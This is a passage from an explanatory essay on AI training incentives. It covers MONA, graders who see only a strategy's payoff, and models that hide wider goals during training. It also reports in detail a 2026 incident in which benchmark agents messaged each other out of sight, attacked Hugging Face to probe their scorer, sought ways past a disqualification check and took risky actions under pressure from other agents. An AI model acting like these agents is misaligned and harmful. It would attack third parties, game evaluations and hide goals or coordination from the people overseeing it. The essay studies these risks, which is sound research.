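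The researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem with short-sighted training in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner. A grader who imagines how a piece of work will turn out may approve of the outcome without seeing that it is bad. In Filan's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the grader approves it because they picture a finished book that will sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. An agent that plans the whole book around the grader's reactions would be rewarded at every step. Lindner agreed that such an agent could do well under MONA. He considered training unlikely to produce one, because before the agent had the scheme in mind, each early step towards it would have to look better to the grader than an honest step.

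Filan and Lindner concluded that the worst overseer is one with an intermediate amount of foresight. An overseer who can't see that a dishonest strategy will pay off has no reason to approve it, and one who sees both the payoff and the dishonesty will reject it, but one who sees only the payoff will approve it. Carlsmith's argument about vague forecasts involves the same kind of grader, who can tell that the company will be successful but not what its success will do to other people. Filan was discussing strategies and Carlsmith was discussing goals, but in both cases the grader rewards something harmful because they can see only its benefits.

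Choosing among many MONA agents by their shops' results over a year could also bring back the incentive that MONA removes, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. The incentive diagram leaves this out because it covers only a single action in a single run.

### Testing whether the goal ends with the step

The closest thing to a test of MONA on an existing tendency is an experiment in the block-pushing world, where Farquhar and colleagues started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch. This rules out the explanation that MONA works only because agents never come across the cheating strategy. But the network was small, and a habit of pushing boxes is much simpler than a language model's goals, which could persist even if the model's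 behavior changed.

A test on a language model would need a step in which approval and later results conflict, and in which the agent knows something that the overseer doesn't. Suppose the shop agent has to install one of two payment modules. It knows that the overseer prefers module A. A file that only the agent has read shows that A will stop working at some point, while B will keep working. To keep the choice clean, the agent can't explain itself and can only choose. Researchers could vary when A breaks:

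| What the agent wants | A is already broken | A breaks during the project | A breaks after the project ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for this step | A | A | A |
| A working payment page at the end of this step | B | A | A |
| A good result for the project | B | B | A |
| A good future for the shop, without an end date | B | B | B |

An agent whose goal ends with the step should choose A in the last two columns. The experiment would also have to test the model before MONA training, because if it already chose B out of general helpfulness, choosing B afterward would reveal little about the training's effect. A second agent, trained on the same tasks and approval but with later rewards passed back in the ordinary way, would show how much the short horizon matters. If MONA training made the model choose B more often when A breaks after the project, that would support Carlsmith's suspicion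 that far-sighted grading can create a beyond-episode goal.

Always choosing A would be weaker evidence that the agent has no long-term goal, because an agent concealing one would also choose A if it believed its choice could affect its training. Researchers would have to convince the agent that training was over, and then check whether it believed them.

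## Agents that risked their own task for a shared effort

Developers often run many copies of a model at the same time, so an agent may be able to help other copies with their tasks. Suppose one copy is repairing the online shop's login page while another repairs the checkout in the same code base, and training rewards each copy only for its own repair. The login agent could stop to explain a quirk of the code to the checkout agent. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

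| | Login agent keeps to its task | Login agent helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the login repair succeeds | 80% | 75% |
| Chance that the checkout repair succeeds | 50% | 80% |
| Expected number of successful repairs | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Helping is better for the shop, but it lowers the login agent's own reward, so training makes it less likely.

Suppose the model has come to want reward for its own sake. It might want only the reward for its current episode, or the reward for every copy that runs on the same weights. An agent with the wider goal would help the checkout agent and score lower, so when copies share a code base but not a reward, training should favor goals limited to the current episode. Similarly, the toy agents of Krueger and colleagues mostly learned to take when training scored each day separately.

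### How a wider goal could survive training

This pressure exists only where episodes affect each other. If every training run takes place in a sealed copy of the shop, the agent never gets a chance to help another copy of itself, so the wider goal doesn't reduce its reward. The wider goal may also develop first. The text that models learn from usually treats an AI as one thing with one name, and developers train all copies to share one character, so a model may think of "itself" as every copy before reinforcement learning teaches it to care about reward.

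An agent could also keep the wider goal by hiding it. It would collect its own full reward without helping the checkout agent, so that training didn't change its goal, and then help other copies later. Such an agent would have an advantage when developers test a model before release. It would try to pass, because a discarded model earns no more reward. An agent whose goal covers only the current episode has no reason to protect the release and may cheat openly.

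But hiding a goal is difficult. The agent has to understand how training would change it and plan around that, which takes effort away from the task. It also has to pass up immediate reward. An agent that wants reward for all its copies can get some right away by helping the checkout agent, while one that wants to fill the world with paperclips can easily wait, because it can't do that during training. Wanting reward for all copies is also so similar to wanting it only for itself that a small change to the model, such as a narrower idea of which copies count as "me", might turn the first goal into the second. Training could make this change before the agent learned to hide its goal.

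A tentative 2026 forecast for near-future reward-seeking AI systems gives a 55% chance that their goals will be confined to the episode, a 25% chance that they will have wider goals and hide them during training, and a 20% chance that they will have wider goals and not hide them. The 55% estimate is based on expectations that these systems will be bad at hiding goals, that their sense of self will be easy to change, and that some training episodes will interact. Little experimental evidence supports these judgments.

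### Agents that pooled their efforts

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents were trying to achieve and what some of them gave up for it.

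Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

The agents soon found a shortcut that gave the correct string for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the string and disqualify any agent that had used the shortcut. They called an agent that had already seen its answer this way "poisoned". For about a day and a half, they mostly looked for a general way to get past this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string they already had.

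Some of the information they wanted was available only to an agent that put its own run at risk. An experiment might crash the agent's run or destroy the software that its task depended on. A coordinating agent often appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues describe several cases:

| Agent | Its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
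| 53927 | Had a small budget left | Ran an experiment that might crash its run; its record ends right afterwards |
| An unnamed agent | Believed it was poisoned | Accepted an experiment that would almost certainly cost it its task if the experiment failed, an outcome that the agent authorizing it called "permadeath" |
| KAM1196A | Believed it was poisoned, but had budget left | Promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, then decided to keep its promise |
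| EARLY | Believed it was poisoned, but had a very large budget left | Hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead |
| 49903 | Still hoped to pass | Proposed one type of experiment and prepared its own, but removed it minutes before submitting |

The investigators couldn't establish how EARLY's experiment ended, or whether KAM1196A ran its own. In another case, an agent told the others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had stopped responding. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that the experiments were the cause.

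### Self-interest and its limits

The agents' interest in their own scores can explain much of the cooperation. A general way past the scorer would have helped every agent, so an agent with days of budget left had good reason to work on it with others. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the labels in detail.

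However, an agent can benefit from the group only while it is still running. Some experiments produced their results after the volunteer had submitted its work, too late to help it. One agent noted in its reasoning that it would exit before seeing the evidence, but that providing the evidence would be altruistic. Purely self-interested agents would also be expected to leave the risky work to others and wait for the results. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding and found only a few explicit exchanges of help.

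Some agents gave help that could bring them little or nothing. One that had retrieved its string directly from the target told the others that the shortcut produced the same string. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that some of the group's projects lasted several agent "lifetimes".

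### The price of volunteering

Recruiters sought out agents that had little to lose. One recruiter told KAM1196A that it would lose no score because it was poisoned, while the information would save "hundreds". EARLY reasoned the same way about itself: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." EARLY still gave up something, because many poisoned agents hoped the group would find a way around the disqualification, and EARLY had plenty of time left to wait for one.

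How much a volunteer must care about the others depends on its own chances. Suppose it gives up a probability *p* of passing, and its experiment leads to *G* additional passes among the others. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction *w* of its own, volunteering is worthwhile when

w > p / G

If the information raises 100 agents' chances of passing by 5 percentage points each, *G* is 5. An agent that believes it has a 2% chance of passing will volunteer if *w* is more than 0.004, meaning it values another agent's success at more than 0.4% of its own. An agent that believes it has an 80% chance will volunteer only if *w* is more than 0.16. So when agents that think they will almost certainly fail volunteer, that is evidence of only slight concern for the group.

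But it is some evidence, because an agent with little to lose still needs a reason to volunteer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by crashing its run, however poor its prospects.

Agent 49903 shows the limits of this concern. Before submitting, it estimated that its experiment could help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk of spoiling its own result might exceed 20%. It also thought the group already had strong evidence on the question, so it abandoned the experiment. Wijk and colleagues therefore support a mixed explanation, in which self-interest accounts for much of the cooperation and poor prospects help explain which agents volunteered. The final sacrifices suggest that some agents also had a goal wider than their own task, though perhaps a weak one.

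A commenter on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a LessWrong post, suggests that some agents may have been following instructions. If so, we would expect them to volunteer when others pressed them to, however useful the experiment was. If they cared about the group, we would expect their willingness to depend on how much they thought the others would gain. The commenter finds evidence for both. KAM1196A at first reasoned that it should "obey collective", and many of the largest sacrifices came after recruiters applied pressure. But the first agents to run experiments that would provide information about the scorer did so on their own initiative, and 49903 weighed the benefits independently.

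Even if some agents had a wider goal, its horizon may have been short. They mostly wanted one another to pass in the same round of testing. An agent with that goal would care about the other runs after its own had ended, but might not care about anything after the benchmark was over.

### How training could reward sacrifice

The prediction that training favors goals confined to the episode depends on each copy earning its own reward. The incentive can reverse if copies share rewards. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI trained the agents in groups. For example, if five agents each submit an answer and three are correct, all five might receive a reward of 3. An agent on a hard problem might then do best by risking its own answer to give the others useful information.

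OpenAI has used shared rewards before. When it trained bots to play the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit" determined how much weight each bot's reward gave to its own result and how much to the team's average. With a team spirit of τ, between 0 and 1, the reward is

(1 − τ) × own result + τ × team average

In the shop, helping lowers the login agent's own result by 0.05 and raises the two agents' average result by 0.125, from 0.65 to 0.775. Helping therefore increases the login agent's reward if τ is above about 0.29.

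Ordinary subagent training may not teach this kind of sacrifice. The LessWrong post points out that a subagent that only reports to a main agent has no score of its own to give up. The commenter disagrees and argues that training a subagent on the main agent's result could teach it to follow instructions even when doing so is to its own disadvantage.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the research model behind most of the activity was trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents without the official collaboration tool found their own ways to collaborate, and training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behavior began as a generalization from training with the tool.

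This kind of reinforcement better explains why agents looked for other agents than why they helped them. If each agent earns its own reward, an agent that asks for a missing file and receives it scores higher, so training strengthens the habit of asking. The agent that supplied the file gains nothing unless the two share a reward or it later gets something in return. The habit of giving might still have developed along with asking, or come from training on joint tasks.

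How OpenAI assigned rewards therefore affects how to classify the agents' goal. If each agent received a share of the others' rewards in training, then it was rewarded partly for their success, just as Mosaic's subagents are rewarded partly for the final answer. The July agents would then have carried a goal learned on shared tasks into a test where each was on its own. If OpenAI rewarded each agent separately, their concern for the others went beyond what their rewards covered and would be closer to Carlsmith's beyond-episode goal.

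### Missing evidence

The scope OpenAI set for the investigation didn't include how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't run the model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. They therefore couldn't test how far an agent's concern for the group extended by offering it the same experiment when its own prospects were better or when fewer others would benefit.

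The published report also gives few figures for what the volunteers gave up. At OpenAI's request, it describes agents' remaining budgets only in words such as "small" or "very large", so readers can't calculate how much of its run EARLY was about to sacrifice. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest of the more than one hundred they had selected. The investigators had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

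The investigators had six days on site, and most transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do most of the reading. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. The evidence for altruism is therefore less reliable than the record of which experiments the agents in the incident ran.

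OpenAI supplied the transcripts, which it had found by searching for agents that had used the message board or shown signs of joining the attack. The transcripts therefore don't show how the rest of the tens of thousands of agents would have behaved if they had found the board. OpenAI reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, but those agents also had more time to find the board and benefit from it.

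Many runs ended too early to show how the agents would have balanced the group's interests against their own. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because of some outside process, and they probably never submitted their work. Some agents that had helped the group for days might have protected their own score at the end, as 49903 did.

### Distant incentives and shared notes

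The July agents worked for days to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. Their efforts depended on what they believed would earn them a pass, which differed from what the scorer would have rewarded. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, has raised a related concern that AI systems seeking reward may respond to distant incentives, such as a promise to reward an action long after the agent takes it. Developers control the rewards they give now, but they can't stop other people from making such promises.

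An agent that wanted reward only for its current action might still work towards an outcome months away if it expected the reward to depend on that outcome. Cotra's imagined company would give its agents good reason to expect this, because it revises its rewards as it learns more.

Shared notes could also widen an agent's goals after training. An agent that seeks reward only for its current episode might read notes from other copies that describe them all as one collective. If its idea of "me" grew slightly to include them, it would still do nearly the same work in the current episode, so it might see no reason to resist the change. Such changes could then build up over many sessions. Developers might miss this because they usually test a model before release, when it hasn't yet read the notes.

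The July incident showed that messages between agents can strongly influence their behavior, though only over a few days. OpenAI lists four patterns behind the incident, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents, however, read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left.

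Notes affect only the agents that find them, but they can outlast the agents that wrote them. After July 13, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a practice the first group had developed.

Developers could interrupt this process by monitoring what copies write to each other. Further training during deployment might also counteract it, as long as each agent is rewarded separately. If a note led an agent assigned to repair the login to work on the checkout instead, that agent would lose reward for its own repair.
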